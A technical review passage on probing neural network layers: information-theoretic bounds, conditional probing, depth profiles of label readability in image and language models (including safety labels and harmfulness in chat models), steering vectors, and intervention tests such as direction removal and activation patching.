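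The data processing inequality applies to whole layers, but most studies probe only the final token. The final-token activation at layer 10 isn't enough to compute the one at layer 11, because attention also uses activations at other positions. Suppose every prompt ends with a full stop. The final-token activation at the embedding layer is then the same for all prompts and contains no information about the label. Any label information at this position in later layers arrived through attention, so the mutual information between the final-token activation and the label rose.

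In principle, most of the rise in readability may happen in the first layer. Nikolaou and colleagues found that after one layer, all the prompts they tested already had different final-token activations. But the differences can be tiny, and a probe with limited weights and training data can make little use of a distance of 0.001 between two prompts. The larger distances at later layers overstate the improvement, since activations also grow. Von Strauss found that the distance between the closest prompts, divided by the average activation norm, stays roughly constant with depth.

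A late rise at the final token can thus mean either that attention moved a label already readable at another position or that the network has only just computed it. Probing the other positions at earlier layers can help tell these apart. If a linear probe can read the label at an earlier token several layers before it can at the final one, attention probably moved it.

Averaging over positions creates the same exception. The average activation at one layer isn't a function of the average at the previous layer, so its mutual information with the label can also rise from one layer to the next.

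### Labels that depend on the model's output

Some labels describe what the model goes on to write, such as whether its answer will be false. If the model samples its answer at random, the prompt doesn't fully determine the label. Suppose half of the prompts lead to a false answer in 90% of samples and the other half in 10%. The label is balanced, so its entropy is one bit, but knowing the prompt still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. An activation at the end of the prompt can therefore contain at most 0.53 bits of information about the label, and no probe there can exceed 90% accuracy on average.

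This ceiling is the same at every full layer, so sampling lowers mutual information by the same amount at each one. Reading the activations after the model has generated a few tokens changes the ceiling, because the activations then depend on which tokens the model sampled, and those tokens carry new information about the label. Mutual information can therefore grow from one generated token to the next, but not from one full layer to the next.

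A probe's accuracy can be well below what the input makes possible. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained probes at four layers to predict which of five ingredients a model would avoid, using its activations at the end of a prompt about a dish. The best, a nonlinear probe at layer 24, was 83.8% accurate, while the model predicted its own behaviour with 87.8% accuracy when asked directly. The model needed only the dish to make that prediction, so the probes missed some of the information in the prompt.

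### Probe loss as a bound on mutual information

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, applied the data processing inequality to depth profiles. They use the same lower bound on mutual information as Pimentel and colleagues, the label's entropy minus the probe's cross-entropy. The bound can rise from layer to layer while the true value falls, because the probe's own error, which is the gap between them, may shrink. If the prompt fixes the label and the probe reads a whole layer, mutual information equals the label's entropy at every layer. The probe's cross-entropy then consists entirely of its own error, so the depth profile shows only how that error changes.

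Choi and colleagues tested this on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers, by probing for which of 76 words a short clip contained. The bound from a linear probe was highest in the middle layers. They then treated all the layers above the probed one as part of the probe and trained them too. This much more powerful probe gave a higher bound at every layer, and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units gave bounds in between. So later layers still contained word information that the linear probe couldn't use. The powerful probe's bound dropped steeply near the top, where few layers were left to train. The inequality doesn't strictly cover the linear probe in this experiment, because that probe read activations averaged over time.

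The shape of the linear curve also depended on the label. It didn't bend downwards for phonemes (individual speech sounds), and for words it bent less as the researchers removed rare words from the dataset. A peak in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect how hard the classification is. Accuracy and the bound sometimes ranked the probes differently. At early layers, the powerful probe had slightly lower accuracy than the linear one but a higher bound.

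Choi and colleagues also propose the margin between linearly separable classes as a measure of how good a representation is. They prove that if a suitable probe's scores separate the classes by a margin d, the probe's bound on the mutual information is within e^(−d) of the true value. But doubling the probe's weights doubles d without changing the activations, so the margin can distinguish between layers only if the weights are limited in size.

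### Bias in estimates of usable information

The bound holds for a probe's expected loss on new cases. If a researcher computes usable information from the cases used to fit the probe, the estimate is too high. Ghosh and Motani (2025) show in *Ordered V-information Growth* that this happens even with simple predictors, such as shallow neural networks, because the search for the best predictor in V exploits chance patterns in the sample.

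If the label is unrelated to the activations, fitting a logistic probe with k weights to N cases lowers its training loss by about k/(2N) nats, which approximates the bias. With 100 weights and 1,000 cases, the estimate is about 0.07 bits when the true value is zero. With more dimensions than cases, the estimate usually equals the label's full entropy.

Ghosh and Motani correct the estimate of usable information by subtracting the score that the same procedure produces on data in which input and label are independent. This removes the overestimate but can subtract too much when V contains complex predictors, so they repeat the calculation with increasingly complex sets of predictors and take the highest corrected score. They prove that the result is a tighter lower bound on usable information than the uncorrected estimate.

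Scoring the probe on held-out cases instead underestimates usable information, because a probe fitted to a finite sample does worse on new cases than the best probe in V would. The two scores give a rough range for usable information. A wide gap between them at some layers suggests that the profile partly reflects how well the probe could learn from the available data.

### Conditional probing

A layer's score doesn't show how much of the label was already readable from something simpler, such as the word embeddings. The usual solution is to probe both and subtract the embeddings' score from the layer's. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this difference can be negative even when the layer contains information the embeddings lack. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for words whose part of speech is ambiguous out of context. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the layer scores lower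 than the embeddings.

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One probe reads the baseline B joined to the layer's activation h, and the other reads B joined to a vector of zeros:

conditional score = score(B, h) − score(B, 0)

With cross-entropy as the score, this estimates I_V(h → Y | B), the usable information that the layer adds to the baseline.

Hewitt and Liang had left open whether part-of-speech scores fall between ELMo's two upper layers only because the word's identity becomes harder to read. Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to answer this question. Ordinary subtraction gave the first of these layers 0.20 bits more than the embeddings and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so the drop was half as large. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, the part-of-speech information that the embeddings lack stayed readable far into the network,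 and only the information already in the embeddings became harder to read. Conditional probing made no such difference for named entities or sentiment.

A layer can have a high conditional score and still contain nothing about the label by itself, for example if it contains only the noise that obscures the label in the baseline.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) used conditional probing to test whether a model's layers contain knowledge that its output doesn't show. The models generate human movement from text by removing noise step by step, and at each step they compute an estimate of the finished motion. A fifth of the way through this process, a linear probe on one model's best layer predicted the balance of the final motion with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a linear probe on the estimate. The model computes the estimate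 from the layer and the noisy input, so the layer's higher score may mean only that it presents the same information in a simpler form, not that it contains knowledge the estimate lacks.

Ghorbani then tuned nonlinear as well as linear readouts for both the estimate and the layer. The estimate now reached 0.89, the layer 0.86 and the two together 0.89, so the layer added nothing measurable. The layers clearly helped with only one property, how fast bodies fall during jumps. They added about 0.08 to its R² early in the process, and the gain faded as the estimate improved.

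Conditional scores are also hard to compare between datasets, because the amount of available information differs. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, a model must infer how much the true effects vary between them. Garg probed for the total precision of the studies, using their reported sampling variances as the baseline. The conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on test data where sampling error dominated, as if the representation had become worse.

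The data processing inequality implies that no activation can predict the target better than the best predictor that uses the whole input, so that predictor's performance is a ceiling. Garg calls the difference between this ceiling and the baseline the headroom. The headroom also fell by about half, from 0.62 to 0.33, because the new data contained less information about the target, but the layer still recovered 95% of it. Researchers usually have to estimate the ceiling with their own predictor, and if that predictor is too weak, the recovered share looks too high.

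### When estimators of mutual information disagree

For the same network, one estimate of mutual information can rise with depth while another stays flat. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from images compressed to ten numbers each. The networks had three hidden layers of ReLU units, each of which is either on or off for a given input. The study's estimator measures how much the pattern of on and off units, up to and including a given layer, reveals about the digit. From the first hidden layer to the third, this estimate rose from about 0.95 to 2.0 bits, compared with a label entropy of 3.32 bits. A standard estimator called KSG, which uses distances between neighbouring activations, stayed at about 2.7 to 2.8 bits throughout.

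The rising curve doesn't contradict the data processing inequality. The pattern up to layer 3 includes the pattern up to layer 2, so what it reveals about the digit can't decrease with depth, whatever the network has learned. The pattern also isn't the activation. If T is the activation and Π the pattern, then

I(Y; T) − I(Y; Π) = I(Y; T | Π) − I(Y; Π | T)

The first term on the right is the information the activation adds once the pattern is known, and the second is the information the pattern adds once the activation is known. The study attributes the gap between the curves mainly to the first term. At layer 1, the exact values of the active units distinguish digits that share a pattern, and later layers give more of these digits different patterns. KSG is known to overestimate in low dimensions, which may explain part of the gap.

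Two other standard estimators rose along with the pattern-based one. One assigns each entry of the activation to one of eight bins, and the other groups the activations into as many clusters as there are labels. Both are meant to estimate the same quantity as KSG, but they ignore differences within a bin or cluster. If a later layer spreads the classes further apart, binning and clustering preserve more of the information. Their curves therefore behave more like usable information than like mutual information.

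The pattern-based estimate also fails when there are too many patterns. If almost every input has its own pattern, the estimate approaches the label's full entropy, and standard corrections for small samples don't fix this. As a check, the study trained a network with three layers of 25 units on shuffled labels from a synthetic dataset with seven classes. The network classified only 15.9% of cases correctly, but the estimated information about the true labels was still 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits.

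## Where in trained networks do labelled properties become readable?

When a network is trained to predict the label itself, probe accuracy for that label usually rises up to the last layer. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and probes often read other properties most accurately before the last layer, sometimes around the middle. Harmfulness in chat models may be an exception, since some published results show probe accuracy still rising into the late layers.

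### Image classifiers

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks, for the ImageNet categories it had learned to predict. They averaged each channel of an activation over all positions in the image, so the size of the probe's input equals the number of channels. The probe's error on validation images fell almost without interruption:

| Block | Channels | Probe error |
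|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 512 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| 14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

Some of the improvement may come from the growing number of channels, which gives later probes more inputs. The largest single drop in error, from 0.51 to 0.41, coincides with a doubling of the channels. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 between blocks 8 and 13, where the number of channels stayed the same.

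Probe accuracy can rise with depth even in an untrained network, so a rise is not in itself a sign of learning. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% over layers with random weights, mostly at the first ReLU. After training, the error fell at nearly every layer.

In a trained classifier, the network's output is a linear classifier on the last layer, so the training loss directly pushes that layer to make the classes linearly separable. The loss doesn't do this directly at earlier layers, so Alain and Bengio regard the steady improvement in separability there as a by-product of training and call its regularity surprising.

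### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a classifier fits its training data, the last layer's activations often settle into a very regular arrangement called neural collapse. In their 2025 paper, Sakamoto and Sato list its three properties:

- The activations of each class shrink towards the class mean.
- The class means spread out symmetrically, with equal lengths and equal angles between them.
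- The output layer's weight vector for each class points in the direction of that class's mean.

A common measure of the shrinking is

NC1 = variance within classes / variance between class means

with each variance summed over all entries of the activation. If all classes are equally common, the variance share that normalises linear HSIC equals 1/(1 + NC1). It rises from 0.5 to 0.99 as NC1 falls from 1 to 0.01, so a fully collapsed last layer has the highest possible share.

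Sakamoto and Sato prove that collapse can lag far behind fitting. Under assumptions about the architecture, the activation function and the initial weights, the number of training steps grows as

fitting the training data: (1/η) log(1/ε₁)

collapse: (1/(λη)) log(1/ε₂)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small), and ε₁ and ε₂ are the target levels for the loss and the within-class variance. With λ = 0.01, collapse can take on the order of a hundred times as long. In a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits, stronger weight decay brought the collapse forward. Accuracy on new images also improved when the classes tightened, well after the network had fitted its training images.

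Neural collapse explains why the label is so easy to read at the last layer. The theory doesn't cover earlier layers, so it doesn't explain why the label becomes gradually easier to read across them.

### End-to-end and layer-wise training

Sakamoto and Sato found in 2024 that the gradual climb in probe accuracy depends on how the network learns. They trained ResNet-50 in two ways on small colour photographs from ten classes. In end-to-end training, error signals from the output pass back through all blocks. Probe accuracy improved gradually with depth, and the network reached 94.8% on test images. In layer-wise training, each block learns from its own linear classifier and receives no signal from later blocks. Probe accuracy jumped within the early blocks and then stayed flat, and the network reached 89.9%.

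Sakamoto and Sato then retrained all the blocks after the jump end to end. Accuracy rose only to 90.8%, which suggests that the early blocks had lost useful information about the image, or had at least made it very hard to recover. Making the label as readable as possible at an early layer can therefore lower the network's final accuracy.

They also tracked the ridge form of normalised HSIC in a smaller network, ResNet-18. With end-to-end training, HSIC with the label fell during training in the middle layers and stayed high near the output. With layer-wise training, it fell in both places, but test accuracy didn't get worse.

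They call the end-to-end pattern "layer-role differentiation" and suggest that compression in the middle layers helps the last layer. To test this, they added a term to the layer-wise loss that rewarded high HSIC with the input. HSIC with both the input and the label then rose in every layer, but accuracy fell. High HSIC throughout the network therefore does not explain why end-to-end training works better. It is still unclear whether compression in the middle layers causes the better result or only accompanies it.

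### Earlier peaks in language models

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of several kinds of language model on 32 tasks, including classifying and clustering texts. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are decoder-only; BERT, which reads text in both directions; and Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

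Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the training task. They looked for the same early peak in five image transformers by probing for ImageNet categories. Accuracy kept rising until the last layer in ViT, which learns from category labels, and in three models that learn without labels: BEiT, MAE and DINOv2. It peaked in the middle layers only in AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token. They conclude that next-item prediction causes the early peak.

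This conclusion rests on a single image model, and BERT doesn't fit it well. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, yet its best layer also came before the last. BEiT and MAE reconstruct hidden patches, and their probe accuracy still rises up to the last layer, which counts against the alternative explanation that late layers adapt to whatever output the model has to produce.

A measure of dependence can also decline at the end when the label is the training target. Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sequences that advance in equal steps and start again from zero after 13 values, with a random number attached to each element as noise. At each layer, they estimated the mutual information between the last-token activation and the correct next token. Their estimator works with tables of Gaussian similarities, as HSIC does. They also let the model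 answer directly from each layer, both on sequences of this kind and on sequences that restart after a different number of values:

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, familiar sequences | Accuracy, unfamiliar sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.13 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0% | 40.7% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 100% | 41.4% |

Chang and colleagues call the peak a "generalization ridge" and argue that later layers memorise the training distribution. The table supports this only in part. Accuracy on unfamiliar sequences fell by 14 points between layers 10 and 11, where the estimate didn't change, and by only 1.5 points between layers 11 and 12, where the estimate halved. On familiar sequences, accuracy was 100% at both layers 11 and 12, so the halving can't mean that layer 12 lost information about those answers. More likely, the similarities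 between activations changed while the answer stayed readable.

An intervention by Chang and colleagues provides better evidence that the last layers specialise. They froze the model and learned only one multiplier for each layer's contribution to the residual stream. Multipliers fitted to familiar data gave relatively more weight to the last layers than multipliers fitted to unfamiliar data did. The peak also depended on the number of layers in the network. On a task about family relationships, a version of GPT-2 Small cut to 8 layers had no peak before the end, one with 9 layers had a shallow peak, and the full 12-layer model had a clear one.

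Word relations produce much flatter curves. For Llama 3.1 8B, Diera and Scherp report these accuracies for the average activation over all tokens:

| Relation | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 91% | 98% |
| More specific terms | 80% | 84% |
| More general terms | 66% | 75% |
| Synonyms | 72% | 74% |

In the smaller GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, accuracy at the best layer ranged from 49% to 73%. Diera and Scherp describe the signal as strongest in the middle layers, but the best layer varied between relations and models with no consistent pattern, and its confidence intervals were broad. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each word pair appears in three sentences, yet the reported accuracy margins of about 3 points are roughly what 600 independent test sentences per relation would give. Averaging over tokens may also flatten the accuracy curve across layers,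 because it keeps the two words readable from the first layer on.

### Five safety labels across 360 checkpoints

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, followed safety-related labels over training time as well as depth. They used Amber, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Its developers, the LLM360 project, released 360 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during pre-training. Each of the five datasets has a balanced binary label:

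| Dimension | Source of the texts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | TruthfulQA | question with a correct or an incorrect answer |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen | toxic or benign statement about a minority group |
| Privacy | ConfAIde and cases written by GPT-4 | violates privacy or not |
| Fairness | StereoSet | contains a stereotype or not |
| Robustness | SST-2 | original sentence or one with the case of random letters changed |

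For each dataset, Qian and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last-token activation at every layer of every checkpoint, 11,520 probes in all. They also computed HSIC between the activations and the label.

Probe accuracy at a given layer rose early in pre-training and then fluctuated, while HSIC with the label kept rising, apart from some fluctuations for toxicity. Probe accuracy and HSIC were both highest in the middle layers, with the best probe accuracy around layer 18. The rising HSIC curves in this study compare the same layer at different times in training, so they don't show that HSIC rises from the first layer to the last. Probes on OLMo, another 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints, gave similar results over both training time and depth.

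Probes and HSIC both score highest in the middle layers, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Qian and colleagues used unnormalised HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, which can peak in the middle merely because activations grow with depth. The probes have weaknesses too. TruthfulQA has several answers to each question, so a random split can put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets. The robustness label concerns capital letters, which a network could detect without any concept related to safety.

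### Steering with vectors from pre-training

Qian and colleagues also tested whether the differences between classes could change what a model writes. At a chosen layer, they subtracted the mean activation of the negative cases from that of the positive cases. For a balanced 0/1 label, the squared length of this vector is about 16 times linear HSIC. They then added a multiple of the vector to the model's activation at every step of generation:

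new activation = activation + α × (positive mean − negative mean)

They took the vector from checkpoint 179, halfway through pre-training, and applied it to AmberChat, a version of the finished model fine-tuned to follow instructions. For comparison, they also steered AmberChat with a vector from its own activations. With vectors for truthfulness, the results were as follows:

| Measure | No steering | Vector from checkpoint 179 | Vector from AmberChat |
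|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 39.3% | 73.2% | 69.8% |
| Informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 94.8% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 36.6% | 33.6% | 33.9% |
| Toxic outputs (ToxiGen) | 9.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Recognising stereotypes (StereoSet) | 53.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Altered sentences (SST-2) | 57.6% | 52.3% | 53.7% |

Fine-tuning all of AmberChat's weights on correct answers raised truthfulness only to 42.3% and reduced the MMLU score to 23.6%. A fairness vector from checkpoint 179 raised the StereoSet score from 53.8% to 58.0% but reduced the product of truthfulness and informativeness from 0.37 to 0.29. In OLMo, a truthfulness vector from pre-training raised the share of truthful answers from 46.7% to 67.1%.

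A vector from halfway through pre-training worked in AmberChat, which suggests that the direction persisted through the rest of pre-training and the later fine-tuning. This makes it less likely that the probes detected only accidental features of one checkpoint. However, the vector also changed the other scores, so it affects more than truthfulness. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the TruthfulQA answers, so the measured gains also depend on how accurately those models grade.

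Qian and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation across checkpoints between probe accuracy and the effect of steering. Both could improve simply because the model learns more, so the correlation alone doesn't show that steering works because the label is linearly readable.

### The dispute over fitting and compression

Qian and colleagues computed each layer's HSIC with the input as well as with the label, using the first layer's activations as a stand-in for the input. HSIC with the input rose at the very start of pre-training and then fell for most of it, while HSIC with the label kept rising. They interpret the first phase as "fitting", in which the model takes in information about both the input and the label, and the second as "compression", in which it discards information irrelevant to the label. The terms come from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 work on small networks.

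The released checkpoints showed only the fall. Since this contradicted the two-phase theory, Qian and colleagues suspected that the rise had happened before the first checkpoint. They restarted training from random weights with the official code, saved the model more often, and found the rise. The check was reasonable, but all the evidence for fitting comes from this short rerun.

A more basic objection to reading the curves as information is that different prompts almost surely have different last-token activations, both before and after training. For a fixed set of prompts, the mutual information between prompt and layer therefore stays at its maximum, and compression can't reduce it. Sakamoto and Sato's theory leads to a similar conclusion about the first phase, since fitting in the information-theoretic sense is unnecessary if the untrained network already preserves the relevant information.

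The changes in HSIC must then come from the arrangement of the activations, including their scale. Qian and colleagues chose the kernel width σ by a search between 50 and 400. If the untrained model's activations lie about 2 apart, a kernel with σ = 50 gives every pair a similarity of at least 0.999, so HSIC is close to zero however distinct the prompts are. This alone could produce the values near zero at the start of training, which the paper attributes to the untrained model's failure to preserve information.

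Scale could also contribute to the fall. Once activations lie much further apart than σ, HSIC between two layers approaches 1/(m − 1), which is 0.001 for 1,000 inputs. But HSIC with the label should then fall too, and it didn't. The decline therefore probably reflects a real change, though not necessarily a loss of information. At the final token, the first layer contains mainly that token and what one attention step has added. As a model learns to combine words into larger meanings, its deeper layers should resemble the first layer less.

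Compression does have a precise meaning with the small amount of noise that Sakamoto and Sato add. For activations divided by their largest possible norm and noise with standard deviation s, their bound is

information about the input beyond the label ≤ within-class variance / (2s²)

in natural units. As the classes tighten, the limit falls, and neural collapse therefore implies compression. In their experiments with handwritten digits, both an estimate of mutual information and normalised HSIC showed this surplus information falling as the classes tightened.

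Their network learned to predict the digit, but Amber never learned to predict any of the five safety labels, so there is no obvious reason its training would gather all true statements at one point and all false ones at another. One could check by measuring the within-class variance at each checkpoint. A fall in this variance relative to the size of the activations would be much better evidence of compression than a fall in HSIC with the first layer.

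### Harmfulness in more recent models

Three later studies found mixed results on where harmful content becomes readable. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) probed for harmfulness in jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) tracked how closely the activation aligned with a "harm direction" from layer to layer. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that refuse harmful requests equally well but have different training histories.

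| Study | Model | Measure | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the case studies | probe accuracy | 76% in shallow layers, 93% at a peak in later layers |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | cosine between last-token activation and harm direction | near 0 up to about layer 8, then rising to 0.4 or more at the end |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen1.5, three sizes | difference in the number of harmful words read from activations | near 0 at the first layer, highest near the middle (4B) or later (0.5B, 7B) |

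Zhang and colleagues trained their probes on 3,600 cases and tested them on 400. The standard error is about 2 percentage points at 76% accuracy and 1 point at 93%, so chance can't explain the rise. They report only the lowest and highest accuracy, though, and accuracy may well decline after its peak.

Mohammad and Bayazıt fit a separate direction at each layer with linear discriminant analysis, which takes the difference between the class means and corrects it for the spread within each class. The cosine between an activation and this direction doesn't measure readability, because it also depends on the size of whatever component all activations share. Suppose this shared component has length 100, and harmful prompts add 1 along the harm direction. The cosine is then 0.01 for harmful prompts and 0 for benign ones, but a probe can separate them perfectly. If the shared component has length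 2 at a later layer, the cosine for harmful prompts rises to 0.45, but the probe does no better.

The rise is only roughly monotonic, although the paper describes it as monotonic. The projection increased in 83% of the steps from one layer to the next for jailbreaks and in 58% for social stereotypes. It passed the study's threshold at around layer 7 for jailbreaks and layer 19 for stereotypes, so harmfulness doesn't emerge at a single layer. The paper's theoretical argument for the rise already assumes, among other things, that the projection of harmful prompts increases with depth.

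Yang and colleagues compared two copies of each model. One copy received only safety training, while the other was trained on harmful examples first and then given the same safety training. They used a "Jacobian lens" to translate activations at four points in the model's response into lists of the 20 most likely words. A separate AI judge, which was not told which model a word came from, counted words for harmful goals or methods relevant to the request. In the 4B model, the copy with the harmful history had on average 0.255 more such words per list at the layer where the difference peaked, or about one extra word in every four lists. Because this is a difference between two models, it can peak at a layer where neither model's own count does. The lens may also translate early layers less well, which would push the difference there towards zero.

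### What could explain the differences

Safety training may explain why harmfulness remains readable in the late layers of chat models. A chat model has learned to refuse harmful requests, so harmfulness affects the first word of its answer. The last token's activation needs to carry this distinction to the output, much as an image classifier's last layer carries the category. Amber's pre-training only required it to continue texts, and whether a statement is true or contains a stereotype often matters little for the next token. Its late layers could therefore make these labels harder to read without making its predictions worse.

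The choice of measure can create further differences, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% while the distance between classes can keep growing. Suppose two equally common classes each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 along some direction. If their means are 4 apart at layer 16, a probe is 97.7% accurate. If they are 8 apart at layer 32, accuracy rises only to 99.997%, while linear HSIC quadruples. With a few hundred test cases, the accuracy curve would look almost flat from layer 16 on, and small errors could easily put its peak in a middle layer, even though the projection and HSIC would keep rising to the last layer.

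Labels also differ in how much of the text they depend on. A single changed letter can reveal that a sentence has been altered, but recognising a disguised harmful request may require combining several parts of the prompt. If the probe reads only the last token's activations, attention must also move this information to the final position, so probe accuracy tends to rise at a later layer.

Some of the disagreement may also come from wording. Layer 18 of 32 is at 56% of the depth, which one paper might call "middle" and another "later". Researchers could isolate the effect of safety training by running the same harmful and harmless prompts through the base and chat versions of one model, with the same split and kind of probe at every layer. If safety training keeps harmfulness readable in the last layers, probe accuracy there should fall more in the base model than in the chat model.

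## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe can read a label that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first determines the answer, and the second contains the label but has zero weight in every later calculation. A probe can read the label perfectly from the second entry, but changing that entry never changes the answer. Unused labels like this are plausible in transformers because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so a label can stay readable after the last layer that uses it.

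### Early evidence from language tasks

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe still read tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equally large ordinary sample. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started from random values, accuracy was 61.4%, still above the 50% chance level.

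Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly, by removing a property and measuring the damage. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's last layer and deleted the directions it relied on. They then trained a new classifier on what remained and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than guessing the commonest label. As a control, they deleted equally many random directions. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal (the words were visible in the input). All figures are percentages:

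| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well after this information was removed. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed word prediction, although six cases are too few to establish much. This result also covers only the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, removing information about phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers.

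A probe can read a property that the network doesn't use. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) attributes this to training the probe separately from the network. The probe learns to predict the label, and its training doesn't involve the network's own output. However, the review also cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that models tended to rely on properties with short description lengths. Readability can therefore be some evidence of use, but an intervention is a much better test.

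### Three kinds of intervention

In each kind of intervention, researchers change an activation while the network runs and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

Researchers can add a direction to the activation h as a multiple α of a vector v, as Qian and colleagues did when steering with checkpoint vectors. They repeat this with several positive and negative values of α, and with random vectors of the same length. If the behaviour rises and falls with α, the direction can influence it. This doesn't show that the network normally relies on the direction, because a large α can produce activations that never occur otherwise.

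To remove a direction, they scale v to length 1 and subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

h − (h·v)v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The control is to remove a random direction.

To replace activations, a technique known as activation patching, they run the network on one prompt and save an activation. They then run it on a second prompt and insert the saved activation at the same layer and position. The two prompts should differ only in the label, since the saved activation carries everything else about the first prompt too. One can also transfer only the part along the probe's direction:

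h₂ + ((h₁ − h₂)·v)v

Here h₁ comes from the first prompt and h₂ from the second.

| Intervention | If the output changes | If the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | The direction can influence the behaviour | The change may be too weak or too late, or later layers ignore the direction |
| Removing | Later layers depended on something along the direction | The network may read another copy of the label |
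| Replacing | The inserted content is enough to change the output | Later layers ignore it, or read the label at other positions |

Replacing activations near the end of the network can succeed trivially. *Refit the Probe* fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model, to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones (parity), then replaced its activations. Replacement at the last layer restored 100% of the difference in output, as it must when only the output step remains. Replacement one layer earlier restored 97.5%, which is more informative because another layer still had to process the inserted activation.

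Barez and colleagues add that an intervention can succeed through pathways that have little to do with the network's normal mechanism. A change in output is therefore evidence of influence, but it doesn't show how the network produces the behaviour without the intervention.

### Refitting the probe after removal

Removing the probe's direction often leaves the label fully readable. *Refit the Probe* trained small networks of several types on three tasks: parity, the combined effect of a series of permutations, and the depth of nested brackets. It deleted the probe's direction at one layer, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. For a transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion, and for a Mamba model on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988.

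The study explains this with an activation that contains the label y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first entry, removal gives (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can read the label from the second entry just as accurately. The network's performance collapses if its later layers read the first entry, even though the label is still present in the second. Its answers don't change if those layers read the second entry, even though it may need the label for every answer.

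The experiments showed both patterns. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, while the new probe read the label as well as before. On the other two tasks, the loss was between 0% and 4.9%. An appendix gives 19% and 32% for two networks on parity, which is hard to reconcile with this range. Neither result shows whether the network needed the label, because the label remained in the representation after the removal.

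The study therefore repeated the removal until new probes fell to chance or it had deleted 100 of the layer's 128 directions. The table gives the loss as a share of the network's accuracy above chance:

| Task and network | Directions removed (average) | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18% (17%) | 98% | 2% |
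| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51% (50%) | 46% | 0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 86% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31% (9%) | 93% | 59% |

The two Mamba-2 rows are the best evidence that a network depended on what the probe read. After removal, new probes scored at chance and the networks lost almost all their performance, while random removal did almost no harm. Removing a single direction had made the same kind of representation look unimportant.

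The LSTM row is weaker evidence than its 97% loss suggests. A new probe still read parity with 86% accuracy, so by the study's own argument the loss doesn't show that the network needed the label. The later layers may just have been unable to use the copies that remained. On the bracket task, deleting any 100 directions is destructive. Deleting 32 gives a fairer comparison, and the transformer then lost 83%, compared with 4% when random directions were deleted.

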